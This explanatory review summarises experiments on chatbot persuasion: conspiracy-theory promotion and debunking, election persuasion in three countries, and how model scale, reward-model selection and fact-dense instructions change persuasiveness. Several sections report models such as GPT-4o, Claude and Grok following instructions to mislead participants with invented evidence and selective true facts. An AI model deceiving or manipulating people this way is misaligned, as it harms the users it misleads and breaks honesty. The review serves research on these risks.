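
The average shifts were similar, but debunking produced more large ones. In the first experiment, shifts of at least 40 points were more than twice as common when the model argued against the theory, and the fourth experiment showed the same pattern. Promotion more often produced small increases, as if people had concluded that the theory might be partly true. Costello and colleagues suggest that the truth may have an advantage when people revise their beliefs substantially.

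The scale's limits probably explain some of this difference. Someone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points, and someone who started below 40 could not fall by 40. The average starting point was about 55, so more people probably started too high to rise that far than too low to fall that far.

Debunking had its clearest advantage in what people said they would share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each post. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

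Promoting the conspiracy theory had much less effect than debunking it. The proportion who would share a supportive post rose by 8.8 percentage points after talking with Claude and 8.5 after talking with Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. Among conversations in which the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

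People may entertain a theory privately but be reluctant to risk their reputation on it. Costello and colleagues found the same imbalance even among participants whose belief had not moved in the direction the AI argued. That fits the reputation explanation, but these participants may also have given the answer that seemed more respectable after an AI had criticised the theory. Nobody posted anything, because the researchers thought it unethical to induce people to spread conspiracy theories.

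### Correcting the false beliefs

Before leaving the study, everyone who had talked with the promoting model read a notice that it might have used false information. They then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o received the full transcript of the first and rebutted each false claim.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. With the standard GPT-4o, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. The false beliefs were therefore easy to reverse, at least for a few minutes. However, people in the first experiment who had heard only the case against their theory ended about 12 points below their starting point. The smaller overall drop among people who were misled and then corrected could mean that the false arguments still had some effect. It could also be because the correcting model answered particular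 claims instead of making the whole case against the theory.

Research on other kinds of misinformation gives reasons to expect some lasting influence. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reviews work on the continued influence effect, in which a false claim keeps shaping people's reasoning after they have been told it is false. Even detailed corrections rarely remove the effect completely. Corrections can also wear off. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites evidence that COVID-19 fact-checks stopped having an effect within weeks.

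*Debriefing works* provides some more encouraging evidence. It followed people for a week after researchers had shown them fake news stories and then explained in detail that the stories were false. Belief in the stories had fallen, although some people still "remembered" the invented events. But *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* says there is little evidence on whether debriefing works.

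Costello and colleagues measured belief right after the correction but not later, so it is unclear whether the reversal lasted. Their design also cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without a correction. Finding out would have required leaving some people deceived for weeks. This is a serious gap because a truth advantage might take time to appear. A false belief might fade faster than a true one as people come across contrary evidence or look something up, though it might not if they never think about the subject again. Outside an experiment, few people misled by a chatbot will be corrected by a second one that has the whole conversation and can identify which claims to rebut.

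### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the average effect of promoting the conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6.

The model largely followed the instruction. An automated system checked its claims against information on the web and rated 5.9% of those supporting the conspiracy theories as false, down from 22.8% with the standard GPT-4o. The debunking model was already fairly accurate, with 4.5% of its claims rated false before the change and 4.0% after.

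Promotion seems to have become weaker for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations, the model did not really argue for the theory, and often argued against it as it went through the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model did try to promote the theory, but its effect was only 64% as large as with the standard version. These figures imply that failures to argue for the theory account for a little under half of the overall drop in the promotion effect, and weaker persuasion accounts for the remainder.

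The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers ran the two experiments separately, and the average participant was 59 in one and 48 in the other, although age did not reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed. The researchers also started demanding accuracy and stopped permitting lies at the same time, so they can't tell how much each change contributed to the improvement.

The accurate model could still raise belief because true statements can together support a false conclusion. For example, a model could cite only true facts in arguing that aircraft trails are chemicals sprayed to control the public. The US Army released chemical particles over American cities during the Cold War, governments have seeded clouds to make rain, and some aircraft trails last for hours. But the trails are mostly ice crystals formed from water vapour, and they last longer in cold, humid air. Someone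 who is not told this may well take the other facts as evidence of a secret programme.

Paltering is the use of true statements to mislead. It can involve choosing convenient facts and leaving out context, and *JANUS* (2026) cites research showing that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect how people interpret information. Paltering is therefore hard to detect by checking claims one at a time. When Costello and colleagues later analyzed the conversations with the most accurate claims, they found that arguing for the conspiracy theory still raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. The models evidently did not need to lie constantly to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasiveness once they accounted for the total number of claims.

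### Which models would promote the theories

The standard version of GPT-4o, with OpenAI's ordinary safeguards, tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, the same rate as the version without safeguards. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), an earlier test of ten models, found more variation. A few models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3, refused to argue for certain conspiracy theories.

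Unlike GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. In most of the others it argued against the theory, and in 16% it refused. Belief fell by 14.0 points among people who were supposed to hear the case for their theory, and the automated check rated only 3.6% of the model's claims as false.

The other new models mostly complied, at rates from 88% for Gemini to 97% for Claude. *Claude's constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes Anthropic's published principles for Claude, which forbid businesses to turn the model against its users. Claude Opus 4.6 still tried to mislead participants. About 41% of its claims for the theories were false, compared with 82% for Grok and 89% for Gemini. Claude raised belief in the theories at least as much as they did, so making more false claims did not make a model obviously more persuasive.

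The GPT-5.2 results show that a capable model can resist this kind of instruction, but not which part of its training was responsible or whether a determined user could get around its safeguards.

### What happens without permission to lie

These experiments measure what a model can do when someone sets it up to mislead people. Ordinary assistants are not normally given such instructions, so the results cannot show how often people pick up false beliefs in everyday use. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, Huo (2026) asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and found that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked about fake images and false claims circulating online and got worse results, as several models repeated misinformation.

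Before agreeing to take part, the participants had also read that some of the information might be inaccurate. Someone using a chatbot to deceive the public would give no such warning, so the public might be easier to mislead than the participants were. The deceiver would not need unusual technical skill either, because written instructions were enough to make GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Grok argue for a conspiracy theory.

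## Conversations with voters before real elections

Voters choosing a president may be more invested in their views than people who are unsure about a conspiracy theory. They usually know the candidates already, and many have backed the same party for years. Political scientists have repeatedly found that campaign messages have little effect on them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether a chatbot could do better in three national elections and one state ballot.

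### How the experiments worked

The first experiment ran in late August and early September 2024 with 2,306 Americans. They rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump). They then chose the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them in a candidate and explained their views on it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot arguing for Harris or one arguing for Trump. The chatbot used GPT-4o with web search and received the person's ratings and written answers. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

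Participants knew they were talking to an AI, but the researchers do not seem to have told them beforehand that it was instructed to favor one side. Nature Asia reported otherwise, but Lin and colleagues write in their supplement that they described the chatbot to American participants as neutral and non-judgemental, and said the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They disclosed the chatbot's instructions in a debriefing before the election. The US results therefore apply more directly to a chatbot whose purpose is hidden than to an openly partisan one.

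In 2025 the team ran similar experiments with 1,530 people before the Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the Polish presidential election. The Canadian chatbots argued for Mark Carney, the Liberal leader, or Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. The Polish ones argued for Rafał Trzaskowski, the pro-European mayor of Warsaw, or Karol Nawrocki, his right-wing opponent. Every participant discussed a policy issue. The researchers used GPT and DeepSeek models in both countries and Llama in Canada, and found no significant differences in persuasiveness between the models.

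### How far voters moved

The table compares people who talked with opposing chatbots. The Canadian and Polish figures cover only people whose chatbot had the standard instructions, 766 in Canada and 523 in Poland.

| Election | Gap in candidate preference, in points (95% confidence interval) | Gap in vote intention, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 3.1 for Harris, 2.2 for Trump |
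| Canada | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 8.4 for Carney, 9.8 for Poilievre |
| Poland | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 9.5 for Trzaskowski, 6.3 for Nawrocki |

The election experiments had no control conversation, so each of these gaps compares people whose chatbot argued for one candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the other. In Canada and Poland, the gap was about 10 points, but the average person moved about 5 points towards the chatbot's candidate.

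Opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved more than supporters in all three countries, partly because many supporters were already at the end of the scale. In the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot seems to have moved Trump supporters more than the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters. The study's regression implies a gap of about 3.7 points among people one standard deviation closer to Trump than average, compared with 2.1 points among people one standard deviation closer to Harris. Conversations about policy had roughly twice the effect of conversations about personal qualities.

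*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* reports how participants said they would vote if the election were held that day. Among Canadians and Poles who had not initially supported the chatbot's candidate, the proportion intending to vote for that candidate rose by about 10 percentage points. In the United States, the rise was about 2 percentage points among all participants. The researchers did not measure actual votes, because they were trying not to affect the elections.

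It isn't clear why the American effects were so much smaller. Americans had already heard a lot about Trump, so the chatbot may have had little to add. Canada and Poland also have more than two major parties, which may make it easier to change sides. The American chatbot may also have been less persuasive because the researchers had told it both to win opponents over and to discourage them from voting, for example by arguing that one vote would not change the result. Two referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu, objected that this sent a mixed message. The researchers agreed, and had removed the instruction to discourage voting from the later experiments.

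Trying to discourage opponents had no significant effect on how likely they said they were to vote. Encouraging supporters raised their stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points with the pro-Trump chatbot and 2.4 points with the pro-Harris one, mainly among those who were not already certain to vote. In Canada, the chatbots had no significant overall effect on supporters' likelihood of voting.

### A ballot on psychedelic drugs

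In the week before the November 2024 election, 501 people took part in an experiment on Massachusetts Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate some psychedelic drugs. The effects were much larger than those for conversations about Trump, a subject most people have heard far more about.

The chatbots people could talk with depended on their initial support. Strong opponents, who rated their support below 20 out of 100, talked with a chatbot that argued either for a yes vote on psychedelics or, as a control, that cats are better than dogs. Support ended 14.8 points higher in the psychedelics group than in the control group (6.0 to 23.7). Strong supporters who heard the case for a no vote ended 5.6 points lower than their control group (2.3 to 8.9). The 193 people in between talked with a chatbot arguing for yes or for no, and support in those two groups ended 22.7 points apart (17.0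 to 28.5).

These estimates are imprecise, particularly for strong opponents, of whom there were only 99. One referee objected that the team had run dozens of statistical tests across its experiments, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Their main results held, but they withdrew a comment on the difference between strong supporters and strong opponents of the measure.

### What remained after a month

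Lin and colleagues contacted the participants in the US election experiment again 30 to 63 days later, and 84% of them responded. The researchers estimated that 34% of the initial change in candidate preference remained (23% to 44%), or 25% assuming everyone who did not respond had gone back to their original view.

This estimate is less reliable than the estimates of immediate effects because it tracks each person's own initial change instead of comparing the randomly assigned groups. If a Harris supporter whose real preference is 10 carelessly answers 5 the first time and 10 on both later occasions, the method counts this as a lasting change, even though the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for the first rating, as the researchers did, does not fully solve the problem. Their simulations showed that the method recovers the true rate of persistence, but the simulated people never made such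 errors in their first two ratings.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. By that measure, 26% of the original gap in candidate preference remained, but the remaining gap was not significantly different from zero. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, about the same as right after the conversation, but the gap in intended votes for Trump had disappeared. The initial effects were so small that 1,936 people were too few to measure the remaining effects precisely. A reasonable estimate is that a quarter to a third of the original effect remained, but the true figure could be close to zero.

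### Which tactics worked

The researchers listed 27 persuasive tactics, drawing on studies of political campaigns and suggestions from OpenAI's o1 model. They had two language models score how much the chatbot used each tactic in every conversation. In the US election experiment, politeness, evidence and replies tailored to the person's concerns were associated with larger changes in preference, while provoking anger was not.

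Nai and Vargiu pointed out that the chatbot was hardly surprising in being respectful and fact-based, since the researchers had told it to be. The researchers tested the effect of such instructions in Poland by giving some chatbots no advice on how to persuade. These chatbots told fewer stories but otherwise used much the same tactics, and they were not significantly less persuasive.

The Canadian and Polish experiments also tested the role of facts by randomly assigning some people to a chatbot instructed not to use facts or reasoned arguments. The gap between opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 to 4.2 points in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 points in Poland. Without facts, the pro-Nawrocki chatbot moved Nawrocki's supporters 3.3 points towards his rival.

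A referee called the no-facts instructions "extremely lobotomizing" because they also banned critical thinking and alternative explanations. The researchers responded by publishing examples, including one in which the chatbot compares Carney to a captain steering a ship through rough water and then to a skilled gardener. The text is coherent but gives a voter almost nothing to assess. These chatbots also did less to anticipate objections. The experiments therefore show that facts and reasoning together mattered, but they can't separate the effects of the two.

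The result still fits the finding in *Just the Facts* that a chatbot could not debunk conspiracy theories without counterevidence. It also counts against theories of politically motivated reasoning, which hold that partisans mostly disregard facts unwelcome to their side, since people who heard the case against their own candidate changed their views the most in these experiments.

Personalisation seems to have been less important. Some Polish participants talked with a chatbot that gave general arguments not adapted to the person. The gap between opposing chatbots was 1.6 points smaller than with the standard instructions, and the difference was not significant. However, the confidence interval runs from a 6.0-point decrease to a 2.9-point increase, so personalisation could have contributed more than half of the 9.9-point effect.

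### Less accurate claims for right-wing candidates

A model from the AI search company Perplexity checked the chatbots' accuracy by looking up information online and rating each message from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The right-wing candidate's chatbot was less accurate in every country, but the difference was large only in the United States, where messages supporting Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than those supporting Harris. With the standard instructions, messages for Nawrocki scored about 6 points lower than those for Trzaskowski, and messages for Poilievre about 2 points lower than those for Carney. In the psychedelics experiment, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two sides.

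The accuracy gap in the American experiment was widest in the chatbot's first message and narrowed as the conversation continued. The researchers also had 12 models other than GPT-4o write opening messages for 400 of the participants, and all 12 were less accurate when arguing for Trump.

The standard instructions told the chatbots for both sides to be "fact-based". A chatbot can follow this instruction by citing many supposed facts without checking them, so it is not quite an instruction to tell the truth. During the review, the researchers changed their own description from "accurate" to "fact-based".

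In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary accompanying the published study, Vargiu and Nai suggest that AI persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'" (quoted by Nature Asia). If the training text supporting one candidate contains more false claims, the model may repeat more of them. This is plausible, and it would explain why so many models showed the same pattern. But the researchers did not examine the models' training data. They also included only one right-wing candidate in each country, so the results may reflect those three politicians, especially Trump, rather than the right in general.

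The fact-checker may also have been biased or have measured something other than accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested it on 207 news articles that professional fact-checkers had already assessed. Its ratings correlated with the professionals' average at 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement, while the professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62. The researchers also showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, who on average agreed with every one.

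Those are good results, but neither test fully covers how the fact-checker handled political advocacy. Some of the published verdicts penalise a message for being one-sided. A message praising Harris's transparency scored 0, partly because the fact-checker rated it "subjective and heavily biased". A message about Trump's education policy, which told the story of a Las Vegas mother whose son had benefited from a school voucher, scored 20. The verdict criticised the story for omitting the drawbacks of such policies but did not address whether the woman existed. A low score can therefore reflect either false claims or selective ones. The people who reviewed the verdicts were also judging the fact-checker's conclusions rather than reaching their own, which makes agreement easier.

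Inaccuracy did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. The pro-Trump chatbot was no more effective than the pro-Harris one, and conversations about policy were both more accurate and more persuasive than those about personal qualities. David Rand, a co-author of the study, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that lies are not more compelling than the truth. These comparisons are only suggestive because the researchers did not randomly vary the chatbots' accuracy.

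### Are chatbots more persuasive than campaign advertisements?

In one version of the voter study, the researchers called the chatbots "meaningfully more persuasive than traditional ads". A referee asked for more caution, and the researchers acknowledged in their discussion that the effects were "not that much larger" than those of ads, particularly in the US presidential election.

Their comparison relied on advertising effects from earlier experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, criticise this approach because the earlier experiments had different participants and settings. For instance, an advertisement might look more effective only because voters in that election had heard less about the candidates. The choice of baseline also matters. Some experiments compare people who saw an advertisement with people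 who did not. Their results should be compared with a single chatbot's average effect, which would be closer to half of the 2.9-point gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots.

Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with a short persuasive video as part of two experiments with 19,145 people and seven models. In the first, which began in August 2025, they randomly assigned some participants to watch an unrelated video, watch a 30-to-60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state tuition fees at state colleges, or talk with a chatbot that argued for the same policy. The persuasive video raised the proportion of people supporting the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22.4 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 18.8.

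The researchers had planned a second comparison, on whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour, but a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. They instead used an earlier experiment, in which an advertisement against the increase had an effect of 9.7 points. Adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants reduced this to 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The chatbots had a larger effect with or without the adjustment, but the size of the difference depends heavily on it, and the comparison has the same weakness that Chen and colleagues criticise in the voter study.

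The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and included newer models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The chatbots argued against each person's beliefs about the same two issues. This experiment had no advertisement, so it compared the models only with one another and with an unrelated video. Across both experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

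In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues told some chatbots to concentrate on giving information and others simply to persuade. The information instruction made no clear difference overall, although Hackenburg and colleagues had found it to be the most effective in their British experiments on 707 political issues. It slightly increased the average effect of Claude Sonnet 4, from 18.5 to 19.2 points, but reduced that of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 to 12.7. Telling a chatbot to use more facts therefore does not always make it more persuasive, though stopping it from using them may weaken its case.

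The immigration result is good evidence that a conversation can persuade people more than a short video, at least immediately afterwards. It is weaker evidence about elections, because people may change their minds about tuition fees more readily than about a presidential candidate. The conversation also required more attention than the video. The typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, while the video lasted a minute at most, so a campaign could show someone several advertisements in the time a conversation takes.

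Both studies also used people who had signed up to take surveys. Lin and colleagues acknowledge in *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* that a campaign would first have to get voters to talk to its chatbot, and that the opposing voters it most wanted to reach might be the least willing.

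## What makes a model more persuasive

Some chatbots persuade people more than others, but ranking them doesn't explain why, because a newer model may be larger, have different training and write longer replies all at once. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to separate these factors in experiments published in *Science* in 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues, from healthcare to national security. The abstract's figure of 76,977 participants includes people who took part more than once, and the number of different people was 42,357.

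The three experiments ran in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. Researchers randomly assigned which model each person talked with, which persuasive strategy it followed, and whether it received personal information about them. In the second and third experiments, they also randomized whether the model had extra help designed to make it more persuasive. Because they randomized each factor separately, they could compare everyone whose model had personal information with everyone whose model had none, with the other factors balanced on average.

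The table gives the main results in points on the 0–100 agreement scale. For comparison, the average persuasive conversation had an effect of 9.4 points.

| What changed | Compared with | Extra effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o | A 200-word message by GPT-4o | +2.9 (1.5 to 4.4) |
| Conversation with GPT-4.5 | A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 | +3.6 (2.6 to 4.7) |
| Ten times the computing power in training | The smaller model | +1.6 (1.1 to 2.1) |
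| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | +3.5 (2.9 to 4.1) |
| Reward model choosing replies, Llama models | Same models without it | +2.3 (1.9 to 2.8) |
| Reward model choosing replies, commercial models | Same models without it | +0.6 (0.2 to 1.1) |
| Training on persuasive conversations, Llama models | Same models without it | +0.3 (−0.2 to 0.7) |
| Instruction to give information | Instruction only to be persuasive | +2.3 (1.8 to 2.8) |
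| Personal information about the participant | No personal information | +0.4 (0.2 to 0.6) |

### Conversations and static messages

Conversations with a model shifted opinion more than static messages, which are fixed texts that people read without being able to reply. In the first experiment, a static message by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted it by 2.9 points more. In the third, a static message by GPT-4.5 shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation shifted it by 3.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the conversations as 41% and 52% more persuasive. The second percentage matches their figures, but an increase of 2.9 points over 6.1 is closer to 48%.

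It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from being able to reply. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so people probably read much more text and spent longer thinking about the issue than they would have with a 200-word message. A longer message might have closed some of the gap.

The advantage of conversation over a static message also seems to have faded. The researchers surveyed participants again a month after the first experiment. Among those who answered both surveys, the effect of talking with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2, or 36% of its original size. The first experiment also included a second conversation, on a much wider range of issues, and its effect fell from 9.0 points to 3.8, or 42%. The effect of the static message fell less, from 6.1 points to 3.0. After a month, people who had read the short message had moved about as far as people who had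 talked with the model. These estimates are imprecise, so the conversation could still have had an advantage of a point or two.

The follow-up estimates cover only GPT-4o without extra training to persuade, so they can't show whether the more persuasive combinations tested later had longer-lasting effects.

### Larger models and newer versions

Researchers often measure a model's scale by the computation used in its initial training. To compare models of different sizes fairly, Hackenburg and colleagues took openly available models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and gave them the same additional training in conversation. Among these models, each tenfold increase in initial training computation was associated with an extra 1.8 points of persuasion (1.4 to 2.3). The smallest Qwen model moved people by 1.2 points and the largest Llama model by 8.7.

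Random assignment shows that some models persuaded people more than others, but it can't establish that size was the reason, because the researchers could not vary size alone. Size probably does matter, though. Among Qwen models with the same conversational training, which have more in common than models from different families, the effect rose from 1.2 points for the smallest to between 6 and 7.5 points for the two largest.

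The evidence that more computation makes models more persuasive is much weaker for commercial models and others post-trained by their developers. Post-training shapes how a model responds after it has learned to predict text. Among these models, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with only 0.3 extra points of persuasion, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 were less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, although they are probably larger. Companies keep the size of these models secret, so the researchers relied on outside estimates. The estimates for GPT-4o in their article and its supplement differ by a factor of four.

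Comparing the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that post-training can matter more than size. The researchers believe the versions are equally large, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, which is more than the 3.2 points their trend line predicts from a hundredfold increase in computation. They could not see how OpenAI had trained either version, so they can't say which change made the newer one more persuasive.

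### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods meant to make models better at changing people's views on British politics, which was presumably not OpenAI's aim in training GPT-4o. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained Llama models further to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no significant difference to persuasion.

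The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive it would turn out to be. For this they used 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew how people's opinions had changed. At each of its turns in a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the person saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

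Suppose someone objects to a new tax because it would hurt small shops. One draft reply might express sympathy, another might tell a story about a shopkeeper, and a third might explain that most small shops would be exempt. If the reward model predicts that these would leave the person's agreement at 58, 59 and 63, the system sends the third. This process only selects among drafts and doesn't change the persuading model that writes them.

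Using a reward model to choose between drafts raised the effect from 5.9 points to 9.0 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). This was the largest gain, and it is the 51% increase quoted in the abstract. The gain was 28% for a Llama model about 50 times as large and roughly 6% for the commercial models. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent drafts, which would give the reward model less to choose between.

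The improved small model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Since models of this size can run on a laptop, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. This is a reasonable concern, but their own system relied on a reward model that was a version of GPT-4o, trained through OpenAI's service, and training it required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

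### Facts, stories and listening

The researchers wrote eight sets of instructions for the model. The basic one was only to be as persuasive as it could. The most effective one was to provide many facts and much evidence, which had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. This difference is the 27% increase reported in the abstract. Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies added 1.4 points, and an instruction based on the style of parliamentary debate added 1.3.

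Several techniques that political psychologists have recommended did no better than the basic instruction. Telling stories made no difference on average, and neither did telling people that others like them agreed. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the person's own values, reduced the effect by 0.8 points. Deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the person's views and listens before arguing, reduced it by 1.5 points.

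These results apply to the techniques as used by language models. In a sample of 1,000 conversations graded by GPT-4o, the models mostly followed their instructions, but people may respond differently when a human listens to them or tells a personal story. The advantage of giving information also varies between models and settings, as Chen and colleagues found.

### How far the number of claims explains persuasion

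Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know why some combinations of model, instruction and training persuaded more than others. They used GPT-4o to measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. In a test on 198 messages, GPT-4o's counts had a correlation of 0.87 with the average count of two professional fact-checkers.

For the third experiment, the next table compares models told to give information with models given one of the other seven instructions. Each cell gives the result for the other seven first.

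| Model | Claims per conversation | Claims rated accurate | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3 → 11 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9 → 28 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8 → 22 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| Grok-3 | 13 → 35 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Every model made more claims and became more persuasive. Across the eight instructions in all three experiments, each extra claim was associated with an estimated 0.3 extra points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). Claim density accounted for an estimated 44% of the differences in persuasion between all conditions, and 75% when the researchers included only models with their developers' own post-training. The pattern was similar when they replaced the number of claims with participants' ratings of how much they had learned.

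The researchers randomly assigned the instruction each model received, so they can conclude that telling a model to give information made it more persuasive. They did not randomly assign the number of claims, and a model given this instruction may also write more, sound more knowledgeable or stay closer to the subject, any of which could persuade people.

Claim density can't explain some of the detailed results. In the third experiment, models that told people what others believed made 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 under the basic instruction, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. Grok-3 made far more claims than GPT-4.5 and persuaded people less. The reward model added about 1.2 claims per conversation to the Llama models. At 0.3 points per claim, that would account for less than half a point of its 2.3-point benefit, so it must also have been selecting for something else.

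Later work supports the idea that quantity matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that an AI limited to human speed and message length was no longer more persuasive than champion debaters.

But the strategies that best change attitudes may not be the best at getting people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask British adults to sign real petitions. The second of their two experiments compared eight strategies with a control conversation. Giving information about the issue changed attitudes the most but produced the fewest signatures of any strategy, although it still raised the proportion who signed by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that combined all the others raised it by 23.7 points. Attitudes changed mostly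 among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Facts may be more useful for winning over the first group than for getting the second to sign.

### The cost in accuracy

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did. The ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation 0.84). However, all 198 messages used in that comparison came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study, so the comparison is weaker evidence that the ratings are reliable for models that made more errors.

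Every model in the table above was less accurate when instructed to give information. The accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62% while it made three times as many claims, so a conversation with it would have included roughly ten inaccurate claims instead of two.

Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one, but the share of its claims rated accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. When the reward model chose replies for the Llama models, accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points.

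More persuasive models were not always less accurate. Among the open models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. In the third experiment, the reward model made commercial models slightly more persuasive without detectably reducing their accuracy. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised the Llama models' accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, although it did not make them significantly more persuasive. The conflict between persuasion and accuracy seems to depend on the method and was most severe when the researchers pushed a model to produce many facts quickly.

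To estimate what a determined campaign could achieve, the researchers used a statistical model to pick out the 500 conversations whose combination of features it predicted would be most persuasive. Those conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The AI models made an average of 22.5 claims in each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. These models had received the instructions and training that changed opinions most, but nobody had told them to favour persuasion over truth.

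### Whether the false claims did the persuading

These results fit two explanations. Inaccurate claims may be especially persuasive, perhaps because an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Or the number of claims may persuade people, and a model that generates many may start making errors once it runs out of facts it can state reliably.

The researchers tested this by telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information. It was 0.7 points less persuasive than the same model with the ordinary instruction to give information, a difference that was not statistically significant (−1.7 to 0.3). This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because the instruction to fabricate lowered the share of accurate claims by just 2.5 percentage points.

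The lack of a link between inaccurate claims and persuasion, mentioned earlier, also counts against the first explanation. In the third experiment, each additional inaccurate claim was even associated with 0.3 points less persuasion, after controlling for the total number of claims. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of errors. Weaker models may be both less accurate and less persuasive.

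Overall, the evidence favours the second explanation, at least for political opinions. In the conspiracy experiments, however, GPT-4o became much less effective at promoting the theories after Costello and colleagues told it to be accurate. The subject may explain the difference. A model can usually find true evidence for either side of a debate about taxes or immigration, so it gains little from inventing more, but there is much less true evidence for a false conspiracy theory.

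### Personal data and tailored arguments

In 2018, news reports about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, made many people worry that campaigns could use personal data to find the argument most likely to persuade each voter. A language model could write such arguments for millions of people at almost no cost. If this microtargeting works well, companies with a lot of personal data would have a large advantage in persuasion.

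Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. In the first experiment, some models received the person's initial rating and written reasons for it. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine further details, including age, gender, education, ideology and party. In the second and third experiments, the reward model could also use all this information to choose replies. On average, the three methods added 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points without personal data, and no method added more than a point in any experiment.

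A model without personal data still learned about people from what they wrote during the conversation. If someone said they opposed a policy because of its cost, the model could address the cost without having seen a profile. The small benefit of giving the model a profile is therefore only what the profile added to an ordinary conversation, and it doesn't show that tailoring arguments to the individual is useless.

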